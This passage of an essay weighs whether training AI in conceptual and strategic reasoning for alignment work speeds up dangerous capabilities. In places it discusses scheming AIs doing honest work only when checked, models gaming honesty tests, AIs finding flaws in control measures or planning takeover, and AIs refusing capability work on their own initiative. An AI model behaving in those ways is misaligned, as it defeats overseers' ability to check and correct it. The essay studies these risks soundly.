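That margin may be smaller than it looks. Greenblatt and Stastny equate months of AIs running at 50 times "effective speed" with a decade or two of human work. Fifty times three months is 12.5 years, so their figure seems to already include round-the-clock work. Without the extra factor of 3, the total is 500 to 1,000, which only just covers the highest requirement. If poor judgment also makes the work five times slower, the total falls to 100 to 200. The company could then do 25 to 50 years of work in three months, but not 125.

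A larger problem is that the multiplication assumes every part of the work speeds up equally. If some of it still goes at human speed, that part soon takes up most of the time. By Amdahl's law, if a share *s* of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest 1,500 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / 1,500).

| Share of work at human speed | Overall speed-up | Time for 25 years of work | Time for 125 years of work |
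|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 6 days | 1 month |
| 0.1% | 600 | 15 days | 2.5 months |
| 1% | 94 | 3.2 months | 16 months |
| 5% | 20 | 15 months | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 10 | 2.5 years | 12.6 years |

One percent of 25 years is three months, so the plan fails even at the low end if just over 1 percent of the work has to wait for people or slow experiments. Running experiments in parallel would help, but some depend on the results of earlier ones.

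This is also the best quantitative argument for conceptual training. Suppose people still have to make the hardest conceptual judgments, which are 5 percent of the work, and AI can do everything else. The company then needs 15 months to do 25 years of work. Making the AI twice as fast would save about three days, while teaching it to make half of those judgments would save more than seven months. But if slow experiments are holding up the work, better conceptual reasoning helps only by making some of them unnecessary.

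The roadmap's estimates are much lower for the period when people are still closely involved. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap estimates that AI will speed up safety research by a factor of about 3 on average in this period, while the speed-up of AI R&D labour rises from 3 times to 15 times. One of its estimates raises the AI R&D figure to the power of 0.6, which gives a safety research speed-up of about 1.9 times at the start of the period and 5.1 times at the end. So safety research falls further behind as AI improves, partly because AI is worse at work that is hard to check. The jump from about 5 times to more than 100 times depends mostly on much more capable AI and on people no longer checking the work.

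### Safety work without a full handoff, and cooperation between AIs

Cooper and colleagues give a shorter argument that needs fewer assumptions. They think that once AI can reduce AI risk as well as human experts can, its output, with or without human help, might far exceed what people can do alone. A lot therefore depends on how early AI reaches that point relative to when it gains dangerous abilities. Someone who doubts that any company will fully hand over safety work to AI can still accept this argument, because human researchers also benefit from an assistant that notices bad arguments, although they benefit less if they have to check everything it does.

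They also want AI to reason better about how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation. Suppose two companies each have an AI negotiate over a limited supply of computing power. To gain an advantage, each AI commits in advance to accept no less than 70 percent. The demands add up to 140 percent, so they reach no deal, although both companies would have preferred an even split. Neither AI is misaligned, since each is trying to get the best result for its company. A similar failure in a negotiation over weapons could lead to war. Greenblatt and Stastny also include hasty and mistaken commitments among the catastrophes an AI could cause without taking over.

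Better conceptual reasoning could help an AI in a negotiation realise that the other side is probably thinking the same way, especially if the other side is a copy of the same model. DTBench tests this kind of reasoning, but the best models already answer nearly all of its questions correctly, so weak decision-theoretic reasoning may not be the main problem. Skill at strategy can also help an AI make more effective threats. Stronger evidence for the benefit would be that models with better conceptual reasoning reach better agreements.

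### Training and testing skills that are hard to check

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest several ways to improve these skills. A developer could start with tasks that need similar judgment but are easy to score, such as forecasting or games in which the player is very unsure how the world works. It could also use tasks very close to the real safety work and pay experts to grade the results. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests that a few hundred grades may be enough to help. Or the developer could run experiments to find which subjects improve conceptual reasoning most, then train more on those.

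A good test of conceptual research makes the AI rely on argument but lets people find out later whether it was right. Greenblatt and Stastny propose asking an AI to reproduce or improve on work by MIRI and CLR, two organisations that do conceptual research on AI risk. The work is unpublished, so the AI can't have memorised it. A developer could also choose a better-understood field, such as string theory, leave later discoveries out of the training data, and see how much progress the AI makes. The roadmap has similar ideas. For example, an AI with only the knowledge available in 2005 could propose AI strategies for people to judge in hindsight, or an AI could design a rocket without testing any parts, which people could then build to see if it flies.

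Long projects are harder to test. If the AI would work for 90 days after the handoff at 50 times human speed, a test lasting a fifth as long would take 18 days and cover the equivalent of about two and a half years of human work. Running it is feasible, but experts might need years to check the result if the work was mostly conceptual. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training several models with different amounts of human oversight and comparing them on tasks people can still check. If models with weak oversight do much worse, the AI used for the handoff will probably do badly on tasks that are too hard for people to oversee at all.

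They expect this testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has to do it in a few months, partly because it needs a lot of human judgment that AI can't yet replace. That is a good reason to build tests and collect expert ratings now, even for someone unsure whether there will be a handoff.

### Why outsiders might have to do it, and what it could cost

AI companies have strong reasons to make AI better at AI R&D, since this helps them compete and they can quickly see whether it works. According to Greenblatt and Stastny, companies have much weaker reasons to improve AI's judgment in areas without quick feedback. A company may not want an AI with very good judgment, because the AI might tell employees that the company is being reckless. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its writers agrees that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

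On the other hand, customers also want AI to do work that is hard to check, so companies might find methods that improve conceptual reasoning anyway. Greenblatt and Stastny don't have a firm view on how likely this is, but they guess that commercial pressure will lead companies to do a reasonable fraction of the necessary work, though not enough.

They admit that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable" if somebody trains AI in these skills. To limit it, they would mostly work on narrower skills such as philosophy. They wouldn't currently try to make AI more useful in general, since that would clearly speed up AI progress. They are also wary of training AI to run very long projects because a company could use that ability directly for AI R&D, although the AI will eventually need it.

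*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* also acknowledges that training AI to reason in fields like physics, in the hope that this carries over to AI safety, is capabilities research that could make takeoff come sooner or go faster. It advises people to pursue such training only with care. But a handoff will require these skills at some point, and training them directly may let the company hand over at a lower level of general capability. Greenblatt and Stastny don't estimate how much acceleration to expect, which largely determines whether the training leaves more or less time for safety work.

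## Why others fear this would speed up AI development

The critics' worry about conceptual training predates the tests. Safety researchers have argued for years about capabilities externalities, the unintended contributions of safety work to general AI progress.

### Safety work that made AI more useful

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* dates this method to 2017 and says it became crucial five years later in making language models useful. People prefer answers that are competent as well as well-meant, so training on their preferences improves both qualities.

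An alignment team at OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, and ChatGPT came out soon afterwards. Critics blame this work for hastening ChatGPT's release and drawing billions of dollars into AI development. Defenders put more of the blame on OpenAI's decision to offer ChatGPT to everyone for free. Anthropic had already trained a very similar assistant and used it for research, and it attracted almost no attention.

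In 2022, a group of researchers proposed a rule to prevent such side effects. Under this rule, anyone who claims to have made AI safer should also measure how the method affects general capabilities, and should look for methods that improve safety more than general progress would explain. One of their examples was anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, so a researcher can raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. But on the trend they found, even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88 out of 100 on anomaly detection, and closing the rest of the gap would require work on the safety problem itself.

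The group accepted that a capability advance might be worth it if safety research could not progress in any other way. They didn't think the field had reached that point, because they could list more than a dozen areas of safety research that have little or no effect on capabilities.

Under their rule, narrow training in moral philosophy is preferable to broad training in conceptual reasoning. Their list of general capabilities includes reasoning, planning and research, so training AI to reason better in general looks bad. However, they expected far smaller side effects from teaching models about ethical theories, because these contain little information that would help with other tasks. Greenblatt and Stastny also prefer narrower skills.

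Other alignment researchers thought the rule gave too little weight to the size of each effect. One of them would rather have ten units of safety progress and one unit of capability progress than one unit of safety progress alone. He guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. Over ten years, that would bring dangerous AI forward by about five weeks at most. But his estimate covered only side effects, and he considered deliberate attempts to advance capabilities much more likely to speed up AI. Conceptual training is a deliberate attempt to improve a capability, even if its purpose is safety.

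The AI company Conjecture took a stricter view in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI above 10 percent should consider it obviously bad to speed up public progress towards general AI. Special circumstances might still require doing so, but Conjecture wanted far stronger evidence than people usually offer.

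### The argument against training conceptual reasoning

The most developed version of the critique is the 2026 LessWrong post mentioned earlier, which responds to the whole family of proposals for speeding up safety-relevant skills. Its argument has five steps:

1. The same weaknesses hold back AI systems in safety research and in AI R&D. They judge evidence poorly, handle messy conceptual questions badly and are unreliable when they have no correct answer to check against.
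2. A method that fixes these weaknesses for safety research will therefore at least partly fix them for AI R&D.
3. If a method does improve only a narrow skill, developers can copy it and use it on other skills.
4. Faster AI R&D brings takeoff closer.
5. Some important safety efforts depend on calendar time, and better AI won't speed them up enough to make up for what they lose.

An AI that is better at conceptual research could speed up AI development by choosing better experiments. Suppose a company has 100 ideas for improving its training method, of which ten are good, and enough computing power to test only ten. If it picks at random, it will find one good idea on average. If an AI with better judgment picks ten ideas of which three are good, the company will find three with the same computing power. The AI can't look up in advance which ideas are good, so it has to choose by reasoning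 about them, much as it would in conceptual safety research.

The critic is most nervous about general skills such as creativity and reasoning about questions with no known answer. These skills might help AI invent new training schemes or find a way for models to keep learning after training. One commenter's intuition was instead that AI progress depends mostly on a few narrow engineering skills, and that a model as good as human philosophers would be unlikely to discover the next major model design. The critic agrees that philosophy is less useful for AI R&D than most of the skills in question, but doubts that anyone can train a model in philosophy without also improving its messy reasoning in general.

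*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* argues that a reliable way of grading research would help safety but also remove an obstacle to automated AI R&D. To automate AI research, a company needs to tell good research from bad, which is hard when the AIs doing the research may learn to fool their graders. The judge that researchers trained on the rated arguments grades philosophical critiques, which is still a long way from grading research proposals, but a company that wanted a judge of proposals could start by copying the method.

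The third step matters even if conceptual skills are quite separate from the others. If somebody found a way to make models much better at philosophy alone, a developer could see that it worked and try the same technique on experiment design. The critic adds that a competent team may be able to reproduce a technique from even vague details, and cites prompting a model to think step by step as an example of a simple idea that spread widely.

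In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, Cameron D. (2026) rejects the common reply that AI companies have already thought of anything an outsider could tell them, an argument he used to make to himself. He points out that some topics, such as alignment, the human brain and most problems in economics, have many interlocking parts and connections to other fields, so people can approach them in many ways. If AI capabilities are like this, experts who have thought about them for longer may still have missed a useful approach. He doesn't know what people should do about this, and accepts that the answer may be nothing.

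One of the test makers agrees that techniques tend to carry over but replies that most of the work wouldn't produce a new technique. He suggests recording philosophers' discussions as training data. A company that copied the recordings could make its model better at philosophy but would need different data to improve anything else. The third step is therefore a stronger objection to new training methods than to new datasets. However, a small dataset that produces a large improvement shows other developers that a few hundred expert ratings are worth buying.

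### Why better AI may not repay the lost months

The fifth step is the critics' main answer to the claim that safety gains more than capabilities do. It concerns efforts such as the campaign for a pause in AI development, which *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) calls "Plan A". Campaigners hope for a worldwide pause lasting decades, which researchers could use to work on alignment. To get there, campaigners have to raise public awareness and educate politicians, and engineers have to develop technology to verify that nobody is breaking the agreement.

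Much of this work has to happen in order and at human speed. Politicians have to hear about the problem before they will support a bill, and the bill then has to get through committees and votes. Governments won't sign a treaty they can't verify, so they need time to test the technology and negotiate over inspections. A smarter AI can write a better briefing in seconds, but the politician still has to find time to read it, talk to colleagues and decide whether to risk supporting the bill. Fundraising is also slow because donors take time to trust a new organisation.

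Lost time also affects many people at once. If 1,000 people are working toward the same deadline and someone makes it a month earlier, they lose about 83 years of work between them. The person who moved the deadline might have made a useful contribution to safety, but to make up for the loss, that contribution would have to be worth more than everything the others could have done in that month.

Differential acceleration means speeding up capabilities useful for safety more than those that create danger. A further problem with it is that some work has to happen in order. In a thought experiment from 2022, making general AI safe takes 1,000 years of researchers' work. Many people can share 900 of those years, but the other 100 consist of four 25-year chains that adding people can't shorten. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Work that brings it forward by two years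 makes success impossible, even if that work also completes all 900 shareable years and so, by any simple count of research done, helps safety far more than it hurts.

The example assumes that AI can't shorten the chains, which supporters of conceptual training dispute. A commenter on the critic's post objected that the critic had left out the extra safety work that better AI would do. The critic answered that AI labour could make up for a lot of the loss, but that much of the safety work they were most excited about would hardly speed up. They didn't think AI from six months in the future would make it much easier for people working on AI safety in the US Congress to pass bills, but they thought it would help AI companies a lot.

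Suppose conceptual training lets AI do thinking work in half the time but brings takeoff forward by three months. A two-year campaign for a law might include four months of research and drafting. AI saves two of those months, so the campaign loses a month overall. A two-year research project might include 20 months of thinking. AI saves ten of those, so the project gains seven months overall.

The critic's point seems strongest for legislation and treaties. It is weaker for verification technology, because designing ways to monitor data centres involves a lot of technical work that AI could speed up. Campaigners could also use better AI to make their case, but the critic expects AI companies to benefit more from AI that lobbies well. The companies have the most computing power and may keep their best models to themselves, and they probably wouldn't lobby for a pause.

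Political progress also may not depend mainly on calendar time. Alexander recalls that until about 2023 people in AI safety considered a global pause very unlikely, and that they became more hopeful after ChatGPT made the public aware of what was coming. So ChatGPT, which critics cite as the great harm done by RLHF, also did a lot for the campaign to slow AI down. If politicians react to what AI can do, faster progress will make them start sooner, but they will still have less time to finish, because public alarm doesn't shorten negotiations or inspections.

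Not everyone who favours a pause draws the critic's conclusion. Alexander thinks a pause offers the best chance of survival, but he also wants companies to be ready to use a lead of a few months well if nobody can stop the race. He objects to people who would give up that preparation for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause, or for none at all. Someone who agrees with him could support conceptual training as part of the preparation, provided it took very little time away from the campaign for a pause. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated whether money and effort should go to alignment or to slowing AI down in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They call the choice "not obvious", and each convinced the other on many points.

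### Danger could come sooner even if AI R&D doesn't speed up

Conceptual training could also leave less time for safety work without making AI R&D any faster. williawa expects it to bring forward the arrival of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals in a consistent, organised way. williawa thinks the abilities an AI needs for a takeover are almost independent of its skill at conceptual reasoning. AI's current weakness at conceptual reasoning therefore gives people time to use quite capable systems for narrower safety tasks at fairly low risk, and the training would shorten that time.

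In the first section's example, AI was good enough for safety work in month 10 and dangerous in month 19 if nobody made a special effort. Suppose conceptual training makes it good enough in month 6 without changing when takeoff starts, but also makes AI scheme earlier, so that it is dangerous in month 15. The gap is still nine months, so the training has gained nothing, even though it didn't speed up AI R&D.

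The test maker who replied to the LessWrong critic also considers general acceleration a fairly small worry. He is much more concerned about skills that would help an AI take over but that companies have little reason to train, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it. Because companies aren't working hard on these skills, outsiders could greatly affect how soon AI acquires them. Supporters of conceptual training therefore need to check what else a dataset teaches, even if they reject the critic's forecast about AI R&D.

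### A bad bet, though perhaps not a harmful one

The LessWrong critic isn't confident that the work would do more harm than good, but calls it a bad bet because it takes on a lot of unnecessary risk when other projects look equally promising. For people who want to hand safety work to AI fairly early, the critic suggests studying midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training and its final adjustments, or stopping models from recognising when they are being tested. The critic also thinks that a lack of trust in AI may be a bigger obstacle to a handoff than a lack of skill, which would make the work less beneficial. They are more confident that the dual-use risk is real and that people should debate it in public.

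This claim about which project is better depends on the size of each project's benefits and side effects, which the critic doesn't estimate. The test maker similarly argues that most alignment research has side effects, and that we shouldn't drop this project just because another one avoids a particular risk, since the other will have problems of its own. The critic partly agrees, noting that training AI to cheat less on its tasks is alignment work but could also make AI research agents easier to use for AI R&D.

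Without good estimates, the decision depends heavily on who has to prove their case. By Conjecture's standard, supporters would need strong evidence that the benefits outweigh the acceleration before they start. If conceptual training is one safety project among many with modest side effects, a reasonable guess that the benefits are larger might be enough. Conjecture's standard seems more appropriate for work that would make the strongest models better at reasoning in general, since nobody could undo the acceleration. It would be excessive for a test that only measures existing models.

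The critic also says they would change their mind if somebody improved a narrow skill in language models by a method that developers couldn't apply to other skills. Until then, they want researchers doing this work to invite others to look for ways it could go wrong, in public unless the idea itself is dangerous to spread. They also want those researchers to decide in advance what they will do if they discover something that would help AI companies build more capable models.

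## Other routes: empirical research first, or better strategic advice

Some researchers agree that AI will have to do much of the conceptual work in safety, but wouldn't necessarily start by training it in philosophy. Carlsmith is most hopeful about starting with experiments. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, suggests making AI good enough at strategy to recommend a pause. Others want tools that leave the judgment to people.

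### Automating experiments first

Carlsmith would have AI first take over the alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. People would then use a huge amount of this research to learn how far they can trust AI with conceptual research, and to make AI more trustworthy at it. He thinks the two kinds of research help each other, and doesn't argue for a particular split of effort between them.

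In some ways, experiments on AI models are easier than experiments in biology or neuroscience. Researchers can study a model's internals as well as its behavior, and they can test ideas at computer speed. Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments.

AI can already do some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models to fix ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). For all ten, it found fixes that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. According to Anthropic, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers.

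But in every case Claude was given a score to raise, and somebody had to decide what the score should measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts this decision as conceptual work and thinks it is often the hardest part of experimental research. So AI could take over nearly all the experiments while people still have to decide what to measure.

Experiments can still show whether a method helps people judge arguments. Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into good philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether these people catch more mistakes after listening to two AIs debate the argument. Because the researchers know where the mistakes are, they can check people's answers, even in philosophy.

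They could also study how well an AI's good behaviour carries over to harder problems. Suppose people can check problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train an AI only on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it at difficulty 3. A scheming AI could ruin this test by doing honest work only where it expects people to check.

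Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can get this far without major conceptual advances. He points out that building an AI that can do physics wouldn't necessarily require much new physics. The comparison seems too favourable, though, because physicists could test the AI's physics by experiment, whereas in alignment somebody has to argue that success at difficulty 2 is good evidence about difficulty 3. Carlsmith accepts that combining such evidence into a risk assessment is partly conceptual, but he doubts that people will need much AI help with it.

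### Conceptual mistakes in experimental work

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that experimental science already depends heavily on conceptual judgment. The commenter had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures. One experiment had probably measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells, which can happen before the cells reabsorb it. The commenter expected some alignment experiments to have the same flaw. For example, researchers might think they had made a model more honest when they had only made it better at recognising tests of honesty.

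Carlsmith replied that he defines conceptual research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research under this definition because people could test its predictions. Similarly, if an AI suggests that an experiment measured the wrong thing, people can often check this by running another experiment.

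The commenter answered that this works only when the AI points out a problem. If the AI says that a paper isn't missing anything important, people can't check that nearly as easily. Carlsmith thought companies would face the same difficulty when they asked AI for better model designs, and would therefore work hard to solve it. The two roughly agreed on this, at least for AIs that aren't scheming. If they are right, companies will train some conceptual judgment anyway, so outsiders who train it will do less good and less harm.

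However, mistakes in safety research can do more harm. When a new model design doesn't work, the company finds out and tries another. Carlsmith acknowledges that the company may not get a second try if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, think such a mistake is possible even if no AI is scheming. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point to tasks without clear criteria for success, where human judgment is systematically flawed. They expect errors in this work to go unnoticed and warn that even correct results could together lead to an overconfident conclusion.

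Suppose a company has five safeguards, and tests suggest that each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all five will fail together once in 100,000 cases. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the tests share a wrong assumption and none of the safeguards works, the chance that all five fail is about 5 percent, or roughly 5,000 times as high. The company could run every test perfectly and still underestimate the risk, because the error is in the argument that combines the results. This is a good reason to improve conceptual judgment alongside experimental skill rather than afterward.

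Starting with experiments probably wouldn't make takeoff come much sooner, because companies are already training the necessary skills. Cotton-Barratt thinks these skills overlap so heavily with those needed for AI R&D that speeding up their development isn't a priority. But the help may come late. In the first section's example, takeoff starts in month 13 and AI becomes dangerous in month 19. If AI becomes good at safety experiments only when takeoff starts, and people then need four months to learn how to trust it with conceptual research, they have two months left to do that research.

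Carlsmith therefore thinks it is extremely important to slow down capability work even if AI can do alignment research. He also supports speeding up AI applications that are especially useful for safety, above all those that overlap little with general capabilities. He doubts that safety researchers should hold back much for fear of side effects, because companies already spend so much on capabilities that the researchers' contribution is probably small.

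### AI advice to stop building stronger AI

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), Wei Dai starts from the same worry as the supporters of conceptual training. He had previously focused on improving AI's philosophical competence so that aligned AIs could help align the next generation, but he suggests an alternative because this might be too hard. An AI with enough strategic competence might recognise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI, is too dangerous while AI is still bad at alignment, philosophy or strategy. It could then help people arrange a worldwide pause.

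Training AI in strategy is hard for the same reasons as training it in philosophy, but Dai thinks it may be significantly easier because the aims of good strategy are clearer. Developers can also start with simpler strategic skills that are easier to train, for instance using games and short business decisions, and work up to questions about national policy.

The proposal depends on roughly human-level AI being aligned. Dai offers it to people who are fairly confident of this but worry about superintelligence, or about philosophical problems that will come up along the way. He warns that if these AIs are misaligned, being better at strategy could help them take over. This risk seems more direct than the risk from training AI in moral philosophy, because both strategy and a takeover involve planning against opponents.

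Dai wants some people to deliberately improve AI's strategic competence, and wants the AI to work with people through advice and argument. Dai doesn't want AIs to stop capability work on their own initiative. They might not be competent enough to see why they should, just as many people who work on AI capabilities don't refuse to. A refusal would also be a kind of misalignment with the company's wishes, which the company could probably correct with ordinary training.

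But companies could also train AI not to give unwelcome advice. One commenter feared that they would successfully use reinforcement learning to bias AI against accurate assessments of the risk. An AI trained this way might be worse than no adviser, because its reassurance would sound independent. Comparing advice from different companies' models might expose the bias, but not if all the companies trained theirs the same way.

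Other commenters expected strategic competence to improve along with general capability, even if no one worked on it. One thought ordinary reasoning might be enough. An AI could notice that the most relevant experts disagree dramatically about whether alignment is on track, and conclude that slowing down would be wise. If so, special training would add little, and anyone who wanted such advice could ask for it.

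Another objection was that many people already understand why building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't get the world to coordinate. Suppose two companies would each pause if they were at least 80 percent sure the other would too. Convincing both that the danger is real doesn't help if each still expects the other to continue. One commenter suggested that AI advisers could help if different people trusted them and could check one another's reasoning, so that everyone knew the others were getting the same advice. Better strategic skill wouldn't automatically build that trust, which would take deliberate work on auditing and institutions.

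If Dai's proposal worked, it would affect timing far more than the other routes. Suppose the training brought takeoff forward by one month but had some chance of leading to a two-year pause. The training would delay takeoff on average if the chance of a pause were above 1 in 24, or about 4 percent. But nobody has a good estimate of that chance, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that a misaligned AI would use the training to take over.

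### Tools that leave the judgment to people

One commenter in an online discussion of how AI strategic competence could be misused suggested reducing the risk by building tools that make groups of people better at strategy. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe several such tools in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026). One would rate public figures' reliability by comparing their past predictions and promises with what happened. Another would give anyone the best models' forecasts on important questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of the benefit to come from better incentives, since people may make fewer misleading claims if they know somebody will check.

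They also propose AI systems that verify agreements confidentially. Two rival countries might each let such a system inspect their data centres and tell the other side only whether they were keeping to the agreed limits. This could directly help the campaign for a pause, which needs such technology.

Many of these tools could run on roughly the models that already exist, so building them should hardly affect when takeoff starts. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) recommends training models on data for particular tasks and making the tools easier to adopt. It accepts that general AI progress limits how much sooner the tools can arrive, but argues that even a small speed-up could be decisive. The main weakness is that people still have to use the tools and act on what they learn. Officials who can decide twice as fast with a tool won't keep up with AI R&D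 that runs ten times as fast, unless they use the tool to slow that R&D down.

The tools also need models that don't mislead their users. Abram Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, worries about "slop", AI output that looks convincing but is wrong. He fears that a company could accept a bad safety plan from its AI because nobody noticed the flaws. He therefore suggests that safety researchers might work on making models more coherent and truth-seeking, even though this is also capability work. A model should correct its mistakes instead of defending them, and be accurate about the limits of its knowledge.

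A commenter replied that work does harm if it brings useful and dangerous skills forward by the same amount of time. If safety researchers only wanted better assistants, the commenter argued, they could get them by waiting six months. The commenter preferred ways to make AI more helpful for safety that don't remove the main obstacles to dangerous AI. Demski agreed that his plan depends partly on how companies behave. He thinks an AI that answers "I don't know" is much safer than one that produces convincing slop, but only if the company cares about the answer. If leading companies would go ahead regardless, he thinks it is a bad idea to share with them almost any insight that could improve capabilities.

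### Better strategic reasoning a few months earlier

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want AI to do strategic research itself. They are especially interested in macrostrategy, the study of big-picture questions about how humanity should handle developments such as advanced AI. These questions include what rights digital beings should have and which new technologies will be dangerous. Forethought suggests that having AI that can do this work even three to six months earlier "could be a huge deal", and that people might be able to achieve this.

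Some of their suggestions, such as collecting training data and building benchmarks, would directly improve the AI. Others would help people make better use of whatever AI exists. Researchers could learn to manage AI well, reserve computing power in advance and prepare to spend well over $100 million on running models. This preparation could bring useful strategic research forward with little risk of hastening takeoff, so it is attractive even to someone who accepts the critics' argument about training.

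MacAskill and Moorhouse praise the dataset of rated arguments from Oesterheld's team, but think useful training would probably need dozens of times more human ratings. Collecting 24 times the current 2,140 ratings, or about 51,000, would take roughly 4,300 to 12,800 hours at 5 to 15 minutes each, which is about two to seven years of work for one person. A few hundred ratings were enough to make Qwen a better judge of arguments, but training a model to produce good strategy may take many more.

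The proposal gives no reason why better strategic reasoning would help safety more than it helps dangerous AI. In *define measure and improve reasoning qualities*, weyxie makes this complaint about both Forethought's proposal and the work of Oesterheld's team. weyxie also wants to improve reasoning, but in ways that favour safe over unsafe superintelligence.

Cotton-Barratt calls speeding up conceptual research "somewhat fraught" because it could feed into dangerous technologies, but thinks it is probably good overall. He guesses that most of the danger will come after AI is superhuman even at tasks without checkable answers, such as planning a long campaign to gain power. Good conceptual safety research needs similar abilities, so AI might become capable of it at nearly the same time as it becomes dangerous, and a modest effort could decide which happens first.

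For example, suppose AI would become able to plan a takeover in month 14 and to do excellent conceptual safety research in month 15. Training that brings the research ability forward by two months and the ability to plan a takeover by half a month would put the research ability first, in month 13. But the similarity between the two abilities, which makes their order easy to change, also makes it harder to bring one forward without the other. If both moved forward by two months, takeover planning would still come first.

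Because he is uncertain, Cotton-Barratt recommends some investment in every kind of automated alignment work. Among the ways to speed up conceptual research, he considers benchmarks one of the safer bets. If current models are too weak for direct training to help much, AI that is good at experiments could later use the same benchmarks to work out how to automate conceptual research.

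## Do conceptual skills carry over to AI research?

If two abilities are very similar, it is hard to train one without also training the other. Critics of conceptual training think conceptual research and AI R&D are this similar. For them to be right, training on conceptual questions has to make a model better at some part of AI R&D, and that part has to be a bottleneck.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the gain in conceptual skill carries over to AI research and how much research progress depends on the skills it carries over to. Suppose training makes a model 30 percent better at conceptual questions, a tenth of that gain carries over to choosing experiments, and a third of research progress depends on choosing experiments well. AI R&D would then speed up by roughly 1 percent, or roughly 5 percent if half the gain carried over. Nobody knows the real numbers, but there is some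 evidence about each step.

### One sentence that helped with many tasks

The LessWrong critic's best-known example of a skill that spread is step-by-step reasoning. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" after a question, which made the model write out its reasoning before answering. This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems from about 10 percent to about 41 percent. The same sentence helped with logic and symbol puzzles, but not with the study's common-sense questions. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which produced today's reasoning models.

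The critic argues that nobody would have considered this prompt dangerous, because it looked like simple elicitation. A safety researcher might have used it to help a model with messy philosophical questions. The critic worries that other seemingly narrow methods may also depend on a general mechanism that developers can exploit.

This is good evidence that a technique can spread, but weak evidence on whether training in one subject improves another. It is also a selected example, since people remember the prompts that mattered. The test maker who replied to the critic, apparently Caspar Oesterheld, considers it an exception, along with training models to follow instructions, which also carried over widely. AI capabilities researchers have told him that training on one type of task usually doesn't carry over widely unless there is a lot of it. When he proposes a dataset for philosophy, they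 often say it is too different from what people use models for to help much. He adds that he isn't an expert on this and that his decision to do the work doesn't depend much on it.

Written reasoning had made models much better at mathematics, but in the 2025 tests described earlier it hardly improved their ratings of philosophical critiques.

### Experiments on transfer between subjects

The critic also mentions that training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. In one such experiment, *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. For example, suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that they are both knights. If B were a knight, A would be one too, but A's statement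 would be false, which is impossible. So B is a knave, which makes A's statement true and A a knight. A program can generate thousands of such puzzles and check the answers.

After this training, which included no mathematics, the model's score rose by 125 percent on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and by 38 percent on AMC, an easier one. These gains are relative, and a model this small solves few AIME problems to begin with, so more than doubling its score may mean only a modest number of extra problems.

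Other experiments found less transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics didn't carry their gains over to other subjects. When the researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, those trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them.

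Safety researchers could use either method for conceptual training. Recording philosophers' discussions, as the test maker suggests, would give a model examples to imitate. Using a trained judge to reward good arguments would be reinforcement learning. If the result for mathematics also holds for philosophy, skills learned from the recordings would carry over to AI R&D less than skills learned with the judge. People who want to limit this carryover would have a reason to prefer imitation, although it might also teach the model less about arguments it hasn't seen.

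Whether skills carry over also seems to depend on the subject a developer wants to improve. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected about 92,000 training examples from six areas. Models got better at mathematics, coding and science even when they trained on other areas. They needed training on the area itself to improve much at logic puzzles, predicting the result of a simulated process, or reasoning about tables. The researchers attribute this to models having already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science in their initial training, so that almost any practice in reasoning helps bring those abilities out.

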